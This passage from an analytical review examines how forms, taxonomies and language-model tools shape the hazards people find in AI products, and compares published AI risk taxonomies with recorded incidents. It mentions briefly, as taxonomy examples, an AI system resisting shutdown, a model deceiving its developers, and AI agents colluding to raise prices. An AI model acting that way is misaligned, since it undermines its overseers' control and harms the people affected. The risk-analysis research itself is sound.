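These scores measure agreement with the engineers' answers, so a model that described a different but real hazard could lose marks, as teams using Security Cards may have. Wu and colleagues also supplied the malfunction, so the test shows how well a model works out a hazard it is given, not whether the model would have noticed that hazard on its own. Stronger models than any in these studies were available by the end of 2026, so the scores may understate what models can now do.

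When a model drafts a list of hazards, the list may influence which hazards its reviewers notice. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reviewers adopt the draft's categories, spend their time checking its entries instead of searching for others, and doubt any hazards they thought of that it omits. Managers may also allow less time for review when they see a draft produced in minutes. Siddique guesses that reviewers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort on checking, but has not measured this.

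Siddique treats the effects as multiplying. If adopting the categories, checking the entries and doubting oneself each left 80 per cent of what a reviewer would otherwise have found, together they would leave about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The draft's own findings could make up for some of that loss. Siddique recommends that people finish their own analysis before they see the model's, much as a SWIFT leader holds back the checklist. The advice is sensible and takes little beyond time, but only experiments with people can show whether the loss is anywhere near that large.

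## Studies of people looking for harms in AI products

People who build AI products seldom have training in hazard analysis, so companies and governments give them forms, taxonomies and, more recently, software that suggests harms. Researchers have tested some of these aids on students and software staff. The samples were small, but the participants assessed AI products rather than clinics or train doors. In one study, some of the participants' new concerns matched particular questions on a form.

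### Three forms in one class

An AI impact assessment is a form for working out whom a system could affect, and how. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, gave three such forms to 38 students in a university AI ethics course. Twelve used a form from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, twelve used the Canadian government's and fourteen used Microsoft's. The students worked in teams of three or four during one 80-minute class, each playing a role such as product manager or users' representative.

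Every team assessed an imaginary video chatbot that looks and talks like a person. Half the teams assessed a version that let users choose what sort of person to talk to, and the other half assessed one that interviewed job applicants. Before and after the exercise, each student worked alone to list the three issues that the developers most needed to address and to choose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness, safety and privacy.

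Half the students chose a different value the second time. Their written answers suggest that some of the changes came from the forms. Microsoft's form explicitly mentions stereotyping, and five students who had used it newly listed stereotyping, while nobody with the other forms did. Several students with the American form, the only one with a question about people under 18, worried about the chatbot's effect on children.

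This study comes closest to showing directly that the content of a list steers people. The trials in clinics and engineering compared whole methods, which differ in their steps and diagrams as well as their cues. The three forms in this study also differ in layout, but layout is unlikely to explain why one group thought of children. The first questionnaire also shows that the concerns were new. It defined fairness for all 38 students partly as not reinforcing stereotypes, but only students whose form raised that idea again went on to list it.

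### How much five students can show

All five students who newly listed stereotyping were among the 14 with Microsoft's form. If the students had answered independently and the forms made no difference, the chance of this would be about 0.4 per cent. But teammates had just spent most of a class talking to one another, so one person's remark could have put stereotyping on several lists. The 14 students worked in threes and fours, so they made up four of the ten to twelve teams in the class. If the five came from only two teams, the chance that both had Microsoft's form is roughly 10 per cent.

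Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and call their evidence preliminary. They also picked out the most informative differences after reading the answers, and with three forms and so many possible concerns, a few striking matches could occur by chance. Two of the differences closely fit the wording of the forms, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

No team discussed the chatbot without a form, so nobody knows how many students would have changed their most urgent value after an hour's conversation anyway. The 50 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of the forms. The answers also don't show what the forms made students overlook, because students could list only three issues. A student who added stereotyping had to drop another issue, even if she still had it in mind.

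Students could still notice issues that the form left out. One student complained that the Canadian form had no question about accessibility, or about which groups the system might harm most. (The Canadian government has since added questions on accessibility.) But the student was answering a question about the form's limitations, and might not have thought of these issues while simply filling in the form.

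### Farsight and the harms people find afterwards

Farsight is a tool for people who write prompts for language models. It shows them news reports about related AI incidents and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, whom each use would affect and how it could harm them. Users can edit these suggestions or add their own. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested the tool on 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts.

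Each person first spent up to ten minutes alone listing harms from an email summariser. They then had up to 25 minutes to examine a toxicity classifier, which detects abusive text, with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version without the editable diagram, or a written guide. The guide combined Microsoft's steps for thinking about harms with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues that PHASE also uses. Everyone then spent up to ten minutes alone on an article summariser, and 28 people went on to try a second aid on a maths tutor. The six groups of seven people differed in which aids they used and in what order.

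People had no aid for either summariser, so comparing the two measures what they learned. On average, people listed 2.42 more harms after using Farsight than before, 3.00 more after using the simpler version, and 0.14 fewer after using the written guide. Each average comes from 14 people. Wang and colleagues tested each group's change against zero, not against the other groups, but the gap between Farsight and the guide is large. Practice can't explain that gap, since the guide's users had as much practice.

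Wang and colleagues suspect that three participants found fewer harms after using the guide because it had tired them out. If so, a taxonomy of 20 kinds of harm might work better in a longer session or split into smaller parts. No group did the middle task without an aid, so the study can't show whether the guide was useless or just tiring.

People using Farsight also listed about four more harms during the aided task than people using the guide. This is weaker evidence because participants could select harms that the language model had written, so the count partly measures the model's output.

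Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid had led to each one. Three raters scored each harm, and they barely agreed. One harm, that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, received severity scores of 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. Average likelihood and severity scores did not change significantly after any of the aids, but ratings this noisy could easily hide a change.

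The aids also changed what participants thought about. At first, most started from ways the software could fail, such as a wrong summary, an approach Wang and colleagues compare to FMEA. After using an aid, more of them started from who might use the software and for what. All three aids had this effect, and Farsight's was the strongest. One participant described moving from "protecting the AI company" to considering end users. Farsight's users also thought more about people affected indirectly and about harms that lead to other harms. Some of the guide's users paid more attention to under-represented groups, and several called its taxonomy a "mental checklist".

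So the aids seem to have kept influencing people after they were removed. In memory experiments, examples often make the remaining items harder to recall. Here the examples concerned a different product, so they could not simply replace the article summariser's other harms, and people could reuse the way of searching. The count does not show whether people also stopped noticing some harms. Wang and colleagues themselves ask how far a language model can help without leading people to dwell on some harms and overlook others.

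### A worksheet or a language model's suggestions

In the Farsight study, the guide and the tool differed in almost everything. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Privy*, compared two more closely matched versions of a privacy assessment, which they built with the same steps and the same taxonomy of 12 privacy risks. One was a worksheet, and the other added suggestions from a language model. Twenty-four people who worked on AI products, none of them privacy experts, each used one version to choose and describe the three risks they thought most important to address.

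Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results without knowing which version had produced them. On a six-point scale, risks identified with the suggestions averaged 5.09 for relevance, compared with 4.06 for those identified with the worksheet. The risks identified with the suggestions also scored higher for severity, correctness and clarity. The model's writing probably explains some of the difference, since participants often copied its text straight into their reports. But the suggestions also included risks that participants had overlooked. One participant said they would not have thought of some kinds of privacy risk unaided, but "I know when I see them".

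To avoid bias, the same participant made a point of thinking before looking at the model's questions about how to reduce the risks. If everyone gets similar suggestions, each person's assessment might improve, but the assessments might also become more alike.

Lee and colleagues published how many people chose each type of risk, which allows a rough check. Half the participants assessed a meeting assistant that records and summarises calls. The others assessed a social media feature that lets users describe in words who should see a post. Each combination of product and version had six people. If each person chose three different types, the counts give the average number of types that two people with the same product and version had in common:

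| Product | Version | Types that anyone chose, out of 12 | People who chose surveillance | Types two people shared, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting assistant | Worksheet | 8 | 6 of 6 | 1.4 |
| Meeting assistant | Suggestions | 9 | 3 of 6 | 0.7 |
| Audience selection | Worksheet | 10 | 2 of 6 | 0.5 |
| Audience selection | Suggestions | 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.5 |

Two people who picked three types at random would share 0.75 types on average. With the suggestions, people's choices were less alike for the meeting assistant and more alike for audience selection, by about the same amount. With six people in each row, these results are best read as showing no consistent effect.

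Agreement isn't always a bad sign. All seven experts who reviewed the meeting assistant put surveillance among their own top three, an obvious choice for a product that listens to every call. Intrusion, which the taxonomy defines as disturbing someone's solitude in physical space, is a more suspicious case. Three of the six people with suggestions chose it for the audience feature, but nobody with the worksheet and none of the experts did.

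Working from a list of harms can also lead to odd choices. In *ECHO* (2025), people and language models matched short scenarios with harms from a fixed list, and occasionally chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that contained no violence. People can still miss a harm that is on the list. The worksheet's taxonomy included exclusion, the failure to give users notice and control, but none of the worksheet's six users chose it for the meeting assistant, while four of the seven experts did.

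### Two starting lists for the same chatbot

The source of the suggestions may matter less than what is in them. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, had 11 teams look for risks in a companion chatbot. The 40 participants were young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds. Five teams started from risks that AI practitioners had brainstormed. The other six started from the same number of risks generated by language models playing people such as a parent, a policy maker and a pharmacist. Every team then worked outwards from immediate consequences to later ones, and recorded these numbers of risks on average:

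| Kind of risk | Practitioners' list | Language models' list |
|---|---|---|
| All risks | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| Human–computer interaction | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| AI system failures and limitations | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Human–computer interaction risks make up 38 or 39 per cent of the total in both columns, so the difference in their number reflects only the longer lists. The other differences suggest that the starting list affected what teams looked for. Socioeconomic and environmental risks rose from 15 to 27 per cent of the total, and privacy and security risks fell from 10 to 5 per cent. The teams with the practitioners' list recorded no failures of the AI system.

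Zhou and colleagues conclude that the practitioners' list limited people to familiar risks. They may be right, but no team worked without a list, so the same gap would appear if the practitioners' list had no effect and the other list helped. With five teams in one group and six in the other, one unusually productive team could also change the averages considerably.

For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people. In half of the workshops, teams could ask an AI assistant for ideas. The assisted teams listed 96 risks for a companion chatbot, and the unassisted teams listed 80. For a system that allocates donated kidneys, the totals were 46 and 42. Each combination of product, brainstorming method and assistance had just one workshop, so differences between the groups could account for gaps of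 this size.

The risks the assistant suggested mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do, while the risks people suggested were more systemic and longer term. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the language models' list was associated with more of the systemic risks, even though the product was the same kind of chatbot. Language models evidently don't always lead people to the same kinds of risk. How researchers instruct the model probably matters more, since one group set up a general assistant and the other a cast of characters with different interests.

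The uniqueness scores in the study by Govers and colleagues don't measure how diverse the teams' ideas were. Raters judged whether each idea was specific to the product, not whether other teams had also listed it, so ten teams could list the same highly specific risk and all score well. Govers and colleagues take the assisted teams' longer lists, with average uniqueness scores no lower, as a sign of diverse ideas, but they would need to compare the lists with one another to measure diversity.

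### Longer lists for each person, fewer harms between them

These results are consistent with lists helping novices consider harms they would otherwise have missed, and also with lists leading different people to consider the same harms. The same list can do both, because each person can notice harms that are new to them while findings vary less from person to person.

Suppose five employees look for harms that the refund agent from the previous section could cause. Without a list, each names refused claims, leaked addresses and two harms that nobody else thinks of, so each has four and the group has twelve. If they instead get a list of eight harms, and each recognises seven but adds none, each employee's count rises from four to seven while the group's total falls from twelve to at most eight.

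The loss is greater when the group's ideas would have been more varied without the list. If all five are engineers who would have named the same four harms without it, the list raises the group's total from four to eight. The employees in the first example have more varied ideas, perhaps because one answers complaints and another handles fraud.

Some product teams may be more like the engineers. Most participants in the Farsight study began with technical failures. In interviews for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), the researchers asked about harms from language models in education before bringing up a standard set of harms, and one of six technology providers raised every harm that any of them mentioned. But in a study by Zhou and colleagues, practitioners working without a list brainstormed 244 risks of a companion chatbot, and only 44 per cent of these matched any that the study's language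 models had produced. A team that used only a model's list could have missed many of the others.

In a 2024 study of short stories, which Govers and colleagues cite, Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a language model made individual writers more creative but made their stories more similar. Nobody has yet shown the same effects in people looking for harms. Wang and colleagues could run a first test with their Farsight data, which include the harms each person listed unaided before and after using an aid. For each aid, they could count how many different harms its 14 users named as a group before and after. If that number grew more slowly than the average person's list, or fell, the users' lists would have become more alike.

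## How published AI risk taxonomies differ

In the companion chatbot study, teams with different starting lists recorded different kinds of risk. Analysts can choose among dozens of published taxonomies, and the choice matters because the taxonomies group risks in different ways. Some group them by what happens to people, some by who or what causes it, and some by the rules it would break.

### What the authors set out to sort

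Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) classify outcomes in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. They wrote for the general public, journalists and campaign groups as well as specialists, because they found earlier taxonomies narrow and unclear. More than 25 volunteers worked from a database of over 1,500 incidents and issues. The nine types of harm are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. These are divided into 69 narrower categories. The volunteers deliberately focused on documented and near-term harms, so an AI system that resists shutdown has no obvious place in the taxonomy until it causes injury or financial loss.

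Shelby and colleagues also classified outcomes for people, with the aim of reducing harm. They surveyed 172 papers and identified the five categories that PHASE and the written guide in the Farsight study both use: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and social system harms. A hazard that hasn't hurt anyone yet is hard to place in these categories. For example, a security flaw in a bank's AI system could lead to several of the five kinds of harm or to none.

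In *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), Weidinger and colleagues sorted risks into six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; human–computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. They deliberately included harms that nobody had yet observed, and marked 10 of their 20 risks, including fraud, as anticipated. When Slattery, Saeri and colleagues tried to file risks from other taxonomies under these headings for *The AI Risk Repository* (2026), attacks on AI systems were among the risks that most often didn't fit. The "malicious uses" area covers people who use a model against somebody else, so it doesn't clearly cover someone who corrupts the model's own training data.

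Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes eight ways an AI system could become dangerous. It combines two times (before and after deployment) with four causes: deliberate action, a mistake, the environment, and the system itself. A fault that arrives in a routine update is hard to place among these, because the company deployed the system long ago but has only just released the faulty version.

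In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) categorized the risks that governments and companies prohibit or regulate, to give both a common language. They went line by line through eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They grouped the risks under four main headings, which are system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. The company policies mostly restrict what users may do with a model, so a model that deceives its developers when no user has asked it to is hard to place in the taxonomy.

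AIR 2024 has 314 categories at its most detailed level, but that number depends heavily on how it divides risks. It combines each discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as age and religion, which produces 60 categories. Combining privacy violations with types of data produces another 72. Discrimination and privacy therefore account for 42 per cent of the categories. If partition dependence applies here, someone who rates the categories one by one could give these two subjects extra weight just because they have so many entries.

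In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell tried to cover every way AI could harm society on a large scale, and sorted these into six types by who would be accountable. In the first, many developers contribute and nobody in particular is responsible. In the second, an AI system has a bigger effect than its makers expected, and in the third, it has a worse one. In the fourth, the makers knowingly accept harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. In the fifth, criminals use AI as a weapon, and in the sixth, states do. The taxonomy leaves out smaller harms, such as a single wrongful arrest after a faulty face recognition match, which a police force buying such a system should still consider.

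### One robocall in three taxonomies

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary election. A reasonable coding of this incident in three of the taxonomies looks like this:

| Taxonomy | Where the robocall belongs | What is prominent | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
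| Yampolskiy | After deployment, on purpose | Somebody misused a working system | Who suffered, and how |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Political and economic; human rights and civil liberties; autonomy | Voters might stay at home, and Biden lost control of his voice | Whether anyone meant to do harm |
| AIR 2024 | Societal risks: deterring democratic participation | The call discouraged voting, which a policy could prohibit | The harm to Biden himself |

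Yampolskiy's pathway leads an analyst to consider the caller. Slattery and colleagues illustrate the same pathway with a similar case, in which someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. But the pathway also includes a thief who imitates a customer's voice to empty a bank account and a stalker who imitates a victim's friend. An analyst at a voice software company could therefore consider "after deployment, on purpose" for some time without thinking of elections.

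An analyst using the nine harm types looks at the people affected. Abercrombie and colleagues let annotators record as many harms as they find in an incident and mark each as actual or potential. Biden's loss of control over his voice is an actual harm, while lost votes are a potential harm unless reports show that someone stayed home because of the call.

AIR 2024 describes this case most closely, since "discouraging voting" is one of its detailed categories. Of the 13 sets of company policies that Zeng and colleagues compared, only OpenAI's updated usage policies covered deterring people from taking part in democracy. A checklist taken from any of the other 12 would not have prompted an analyst to consider that hazard. AIR 2024 and the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues both came out several months after the call, so AIR 2024's close fit is not evidence of foresight.

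None of the three codings shows how the call got through. The voice software may not have checked whether Biden had agreed to the imitation, and the phone companies may have had no way to recognise it. An STPA team would be more likely to raise these possibilities, because it would draw the software company and the phone companies as controllers and ask what each should have stopped.

### How MIT's repository grew to 1,725 risks

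The MIT AI Risk Repository, which supplied the 24 categories for the Delphi study, collects many of these taxonomies. Slattery and colleagues found more than 17,000 documents by searching research databases in April 2024, following citations and taking suggestions from experts. They used software that learned from their choices to decide which documents to screen, then read 91 in full and kept 43. By December 2025, people had recommended another 122 documents, of which the team accepted 31. The version published in March 2026 draws on 74 frameworks, the team's word for any taxonomy or other structured list of risks.

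The team copied every category and subcategory of risk word for word from the frameworks, which gave 1,725 entries. These cover fewer than 1,725 different risks, because some entries overlap. If a framework has a heading for privacy risks and an entry under it about leaks of sensitive information, both count. A risk listed in ten frameworks counts ten times.

Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. They took an existing taxonomy, tried to classify a sample of risks with it, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated this with more risks. They went through the whole process twice because some frameworks dealt mainly with causes and others with kinds of hazard and harm.

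The AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy started from Yampolskiy's eight pathways to dangerous AI. Coders found "cause" too broad to apply consistently, so the team replaced it with "entity". The final version classifies each risk by entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other).

The AI Risk Repository based its domain taxonomy on Weidinger's six areas. After coding 100 risks, it added a seventh area for failures and limitations of AI systems. After another 100, it reworded headings that applied only to language models. It then coded the remaining 577 risks in the collection at that time, and split misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities into separate subdomains. The second draft had a separate heading for lethal autonomous weapons, but the third did not, and the subject now comes mainly under cyberattacks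 and weapons. The first published version had 23 subdomains. A 24th, multi-agent risks, was added later and covers AI systems that clash, collude or fail to coordinate.

The domain taxonomy allows risks to overlap several domains, but coders had to choose the single most relevant subdomain for each entry. The New Hampshire robocall could reasonably go under disinformation at scale, or under fraud and targeted manipulation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* illustrates the second subdomain with the example of impersonating a trusted person for money. If the robocall were filed under fraud, someone looking up election risks might miss it. Hutiri and colleagues object on similar grounds to filing all impersonation under fraud.

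One person usually coded each risk and discussed it with the team when necessary. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would assign risks to the same categories. The two researchers who compared risks at the warfarin clinic agreed only moderately at first, so the repository's exact percentages deserve some caution.

### How much of the scheme a typical framework covers

The median framework covers 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains (33 per cent), and the range is from 1 to 20. When MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced the first version, frameworks covered an average of 34 per cent of its 23 subdomains, so adding 31 frameworks hardly changed typical coverage. The highest coverage rose from about 70 to 83 per cent.

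Slattery and colleagues' coding of the six taxonomies described above gives these results:

| Taxonomy | Subdomains covered, out of 24 | Domains with no entries |
|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 13 | AI system safety |
| Weidinger and colleagues | 13 | AI system safety |
| AIR 2024 | 11 | AI system safety; misinformation |
| Shelby and colleagues | 10 | AI system safety |
| Critch and Russell | 4 | Discrimination; privacy and security; misinformation; human–computer interaction |
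| Yampolskiy | 4 | Discrimination; misinformation; human–computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental |

The table suggests that an analyst who chose any of the first four frameworks would have no heading for failures of the AI system itself, a domain that appears in 78 per cent of all the frameworks. The two low scores are harder to interpret. Critch and Russell's types are broad enough to cover many hazards, including widespread discrimination. Their taxonomy scores 4 mainly because they divided the subject by accountability, so few of their entries correspond to a particular subdomain.

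A high score can also be misleading, because a framework needs only one entry to cover a subdomain. Cyberattacks and biological weapons share a subdomain, so a framework that mentions only malware gets the same credit as one that discusses both at length. The most thorough framework in the first version had no entry in about 30 per cent of the subdomains. MIT CSAIL described this as overlooking about 30 per cent of the risks identified across all the frameworks, but it could have missed many more individual risks.

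### Whether a rare category is a blind spot

The two rarest subdomains are AI welfare (the interests and possible rights of AI systems themselves), which only 2 frameworks list, and multi-agent risks, which 5 list. Peter Slattery, who leads the project, told MIT CSAIL he worried that decision-makers who relied on incomplete overviews could "develop collective blind spots". The low counts don't by themselves show that these two subjects are blind spots.

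However, a count of published lists can't show what analysts using them would miss. Authors may have left a subject out because, for example, it drew little attention when they wrote. In Slattery and colleagues' data, multi-agent risks appear in none of the 41 frameworks from before 2024, 2 of the 20 from 2024 and 3 of the 11 from 2025. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the subject is new and gaining attention.

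Age can't explain why only two frameworks include AI welfare, since one of them dates from 2016. The writers' views of its importance probably matter more. Many may doubt that an AI system can have experiences at all, or think that the question can wait, and so may have left AI welfare out deliberately rather than overlooked it. They could be wrong, and Slattery and colleagues argue that the subject deserves attention until people can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems.

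Scope also affects the counts. Thirteen of the frameworks deal specifically with large language models and ten with generative AI, and these may have been written with a single chatbot in mind. The repository team also excluded documents about only one category of risk, which would tend to keep out specialist work on AI welfare. *Taking AI welfare seriously*, a 2024 report by Long and colleagues, is not among the 74 frameworks, although Slattery and colleagues cite it when they call for more attention to the subject.

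Few frameworks may list a risk even when researchers have studied it, and unequal performance across groups is the clearest example. Only 16 per cent of the frameworks list it, which makes it one of the four rarest subdomains, while 63 per cent list unfair discrimination, the most common. The figure for unequal performance is low largely because the repository divides bias in AI systems between these two subdomains, and coders put most of the entries under unfair discrimination.

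The MIT AI Risk Initiative found a similar ranking when it used a language model to compare about 1,000 policy documents, mostly proposals from the US government, with the same 24 subdomains. AI welfare and multi-agent risks were again among the least covered. This makes it less likely that the team happened to pick unusual frameworks. But lawmakers may leave these subjects out because no legal framework exists for them yet. The comparison also used the same categories, so it can't reveal a subject that the categories omit.

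Analysts can also miss a hazard that belongs to a common category. More than half of the frameworks list privacy, but Slattery and colleagues point out that the word can mean protection from a model leaking its training data or freedom from government surveillance. A team that thinks only of leaks can tick "privacy" without considering surveillance.

Researchers could test directly whether omitting a hazard from a taxonomy makes analysts less likely to notice it. They could give some analysts a taxonomy with no multi-agent heading and others no list, then ask both groups to assess an online market run by AI agents. If fewer analysts with the taxonomy noticed that the agents could collude to raise prices, the omission would have created a blind spot.

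### Gaps measured with an inherited ruler

Slattery and colleagues took the repository's categories largely from Weidinger's taxonomy, then used them to identify gaps in a set of frameworks that included Weidinger's. They revised the categories until every risk fit somewhere, but they did not design the divisions from scratch, and they acknowledge that starting from an existing framework imposes a particular "lens".

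The effect is clearest in the lowest score, which belongs to Hammond and colleagues' (2025) report on multi-agent risks. The report distinguishes failures of coordination, conflict and collusion, but covers only 1 of the repository's 24 subdomains, or 4 per cent. If the repository split that subdomain into three, one for each type of failure, it would have 26 subdomains. Hammond's report would then score 3 out of 26, or 12 per cent, and Weidinger's taxonomy would fall from 54 to 50 per cent, even though neither document had changed.

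Adding a category late can also make older work seem to omit risks that it covers. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell discuss harm from many AI systems interacting in unexpected ways, but the repository's coding does not list multi-agent risks for the paper. The paper was in the collection before that subdomain existed. If the coders did not recheck the older frameworks after adding the subdomain, the count of zero before 2024 partly reflects when they added it.

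The frameworks also influence one another. Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of the 74, so any omission those papers share counts three times. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) has the highest score, 20 out of 24, and describes the repository as the work most similar to it. A 2025 taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues scores 18 and is one of the two that list AI welfare. Uuk and Slattery worked on both that taxonomy and the repository. Authors who know the repository's categories can presumably cover them more easily.

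Because these taxonomies share sources, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are complete, just as agreement between two teams is weaker evidence if both used the same list.

### Causes filed next to effects

Slattery and colleagues say that their domain taxonomy classifies risks by their effects, as it does with loss of privacy and unfair discrimination. But several of its subdomains are causes of harm, such as competition between developers, weak regulation and models that nobody can interpret. Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish causes from harms by defining a risk source as something that can give rise to a risk and that comes before the harm in the causal chain. They compare their own risk sources with the risks in Slattery and colleagues' repository.

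One accident can involve five of the repository's 24 subdomains. Suppose a company releases a medical chatbot too early because a rival is about to launch one (competitive dynamics), and no regulator checks it (governance failure). The chatbot handles unusual symptoms badly (lack of robustness) and gives a patient wrong advice (false information). The patient trusts it instead of seeing a doctor (overreliance) and becomes seriously ill. Abercrombie and colleagues have a heading for physical injury, but none of the repository's subdomains is simply that.

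The mixture causes problems when people count or rate risks. An assessor who estimates the chance of harm under each of the five subdomains and adds the results may count the same accident five times. If she assigns the accident to only one subdomain, the totals depend on which link in the chain she considers most important.

Overlapping categories may help someone searching for hazards. If an accident fits under five headings, an analyst who doesn't think of it under "false information" has four more chances to do so. But she might write "rival may launch first" under "competitive dynamics" and move on to the next heading without asking what would happen to patients.

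### Complete by logic, but no help to memory

Some taxonomies are complete by definition. If an analyst sorts harms by whether somebody intended them, every possible harm fits one of the two categories, including harms that nobody has imagined yet. But the heading "harms that nobody intended", which support theory would call a packed description, gives an analyst very little help in finding problems with the refund agent.

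More questions of this kind produce smaller categories but not necessarily better cues. In the repository's causal taxonomy, the case of the blind customer who can't photograph her damaged goods might be classified as an unintentional harm caused by an AI system after deployment. About 14 per cent of the coded risks, or roughly 200, are in the same category. An analyst who has already thought of her case can classify it, but the three labels are unlikely to bring it to mind. The heading "Unequal performance across groups" might, although logic can't guarantee that a list of such headings is complete.

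A catch-all category makes any list complete. Adding "anything else" to HAZOP's guidewords, for example, would make them cover every deviation. The causal taxonomy allows "other" as an answer for entity, intent and timing, so coders can classify even a vague entry, but an analyst learns almost nothing about a hazard coded "other" on all three. Coders chose that combination in 8 per cent of cases, making it the fourth most common of the 27 possible combinations.

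Critch and Russell also designed their taxonomy to be exhaustive, but they added stories that show how each type of harm could come about. The stories probably help readers imagine hazards more than the taxonomy's logic does, but they could also make readers fixate on the scenarios described.

A complete classification is more useful for checking a list of risks once it has been written. Slattery and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the risks they coded arise after deployment and 13 per cent before it. More may go wrong once people use a system, so this doesn't prove that the frameworks neglect development. But a team that sees the same pattern in its own list has a reason to re-examine its training data and tests for risks it missed.

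## Listed risks compared with recorded incidents

Researchers use incident databases to see which taxonomies best match what actually goes wrong, which comparing taxonomies with one another can't show. These databases are public collections of reported cases where an AI system did harm or nearly did. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 869 such incidents with the risks that researchers list and those that developers describe for their own models.

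### An empty box on 50,000 forms

Developers describe a model's uses and limits in a document called a model card. In July 2024, Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Of these, 64,116 (14 per cent) had a section on risks, limitations, bias or something similar. The team used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract the individual risks, and had 2,863 after removing duplicates.

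About 85 per cent of the risk sections held no substantive information about risk. In 52,983 of them, the developer ignored the template's prompt about risks and left the default text in place, even while describing their own model. People in experiments and workshops have agreed to spend time on a list, so those studies may overstate the effect of a list in ordinary use.

The 85 per cent figure partly reflects the template, because developers with nothing to say about risk leave its risk section empty, whereas without a template they would omit the section. In a snapshot from October 2022, fewer than a tenth of the risk sections were empty, perhaps because fewer cards used the template then. A fairer comparison is the share of all cards that gave any real information about risk, which fell from about 13 per cent in 2022 to 2 per cent in 2024. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models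 are adaptations of older ones. Most of the sections with real content repeated text from another card.

### What developers, researchers and the press stress

Rao and colleagues sorted all three sets into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which also supplied the researchers' risks (967 at the time). The researchers' combined share for the first two domains is 100% minus the shares for the other five.

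| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40%, with the next row | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | Included above | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human–computer interaction | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

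Developers mostly wrote about bias and technical limits they could observe while testing, such as errors on long texts. Researchers devoted far more space to governance, inequality and the loss of human control over decisions. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation, which they describe as the largest share of incidents. That is true only if the two are combined, at 35 per cent. The largest single domain is discrimination and toxicity, and the two domains that developers stress account for 51 per cent of incidents.

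Malicious use accounts for 4 per cent of the risks developers list but 22 per cent of recorded incidents. Some of this gap may be harmless, since a developer who uploads a small program for sorting text has little reason to discuss deepfake scams.

The evidence that researchers overlooked some risks is much weaker. Shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so when researchers write more about inequality, the share for fraud falls. If the socioeconomic and human–computer interaction domains are left out of both columns, malicious use makes up about 23 per cent of both the researchers' risks and the incidents. Misinformation still makes up a smaller share of the risks (8 per cent) than of the incidents (14 per cent). In the full list, malicious use accounts for 17 per cent of the 967 entries, or more than 160, so researchers did not overlook it.

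### How the sorting affects the result

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify each of the developers' risks and each incident three times, and kept any category that came up at least twice. This makes the labels more consistent, but the model can still repeat an error across all three runs.

As a test, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the repository's risks, which people had already labelled, and it chose the same domain 83 per cent of the time. Many of the disagreements involved risks that fit more than one domain. One entry described how AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. GPT-4o put it under misinformation, while the repository's coders had put it under discrimination. Rao and colleagues reasonably decline to call such disagreements errors. But if both answers are defensible, the percentages depend on which one the sorter picks.

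GPT-4o seems to over-assign risks to malicious use. It put 32 risks in that domain that people had put in others, more than for any other domain. The comparison uses human labels for the researchers' risks but GPT-4o's labels for the incidents. The 32 risks are about 3 per cent of the repository, and researchers and incidents differ by 5 points on malicious use, so the same tendency could explain part of that gap unless GPT-4o also moved many risks out of the domain. Rao and colleagues report no similar check on the incident labels. They also give the same 44 and 37 per cent for the developers' distinct risks as for the full set with repeats, so it isn't clear which set these figures describe.

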